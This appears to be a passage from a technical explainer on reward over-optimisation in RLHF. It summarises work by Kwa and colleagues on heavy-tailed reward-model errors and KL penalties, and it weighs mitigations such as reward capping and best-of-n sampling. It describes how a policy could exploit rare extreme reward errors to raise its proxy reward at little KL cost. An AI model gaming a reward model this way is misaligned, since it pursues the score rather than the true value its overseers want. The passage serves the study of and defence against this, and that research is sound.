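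Suppose the proxy reward's error on the starting policy's responses exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A new policy could produce them 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the expected proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Making errors above a million occur once in 100,000 responses would give the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the error were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 15 would take at least 112 nats.

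Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy's average true value can hardly rise above the starting level. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training might not find them, because an algorithm that learns from its own samples would first have to generate a one-in-a-billion response with an extremely high proxy reward.

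When the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Light tails alone do not guarantee this. In one counterexample, the true value V is standard normal, and the error X has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high totals of V + X come almost entirely from the error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average of V falls to 0 as we select for higher totals. It approaches 1 instead, because when V is near 1, a smaller error is enough to reach the same total. Their point still holds, since further selection brings no further gain.

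Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models of the time. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 were approximately normally distributed. A search for high-scoring sequences found some so improbable that producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They attribute the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between the error and the true value.

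A Gaussian posterior can represent heavy-tailed errors only across many responses. For any one response, it makes extreme errors almost impossible, whereas under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Across many responses, Gaussian errors with different variances can combine into a heavy-tailed distribution, and the Student-t is one such mixture. But the posterior variance would have to be very large for the responses with extreme errors, and it isn't when the model is missing a feature.

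A heavy-tailed posterior would create another difficulty. The KL adversary described earlier could lower a response's expected reward without limit while diverging very little from the posterior, so every response with a heavy lower tail would get a score of minus infinity.

The tails of the link describe how often a labeller picks the lower-reward response. They don't determine the tails of X, the error in the learned reward across the responses a policy might write. A reward model can therefore have heavy-tailed errors with either a probit or a logit link. The logistic distribution is itself light-tailed by this definition, like the normal, because its tails shrink exponentially.

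Some limits on optimisation work without an accurate posterior. Capping the reward removes the gain from extreme errors, although Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the objective when true values are heavy-tailed, as with a trading system's profits. Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as probable as before. At n = 64, the one-in-a-billion responses above would appear at most 64 times in a billion, whereas the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats made them ten million times as common. Best-of-n gives much less protection against padding, because language models pad often enough for 64 samples to include it.
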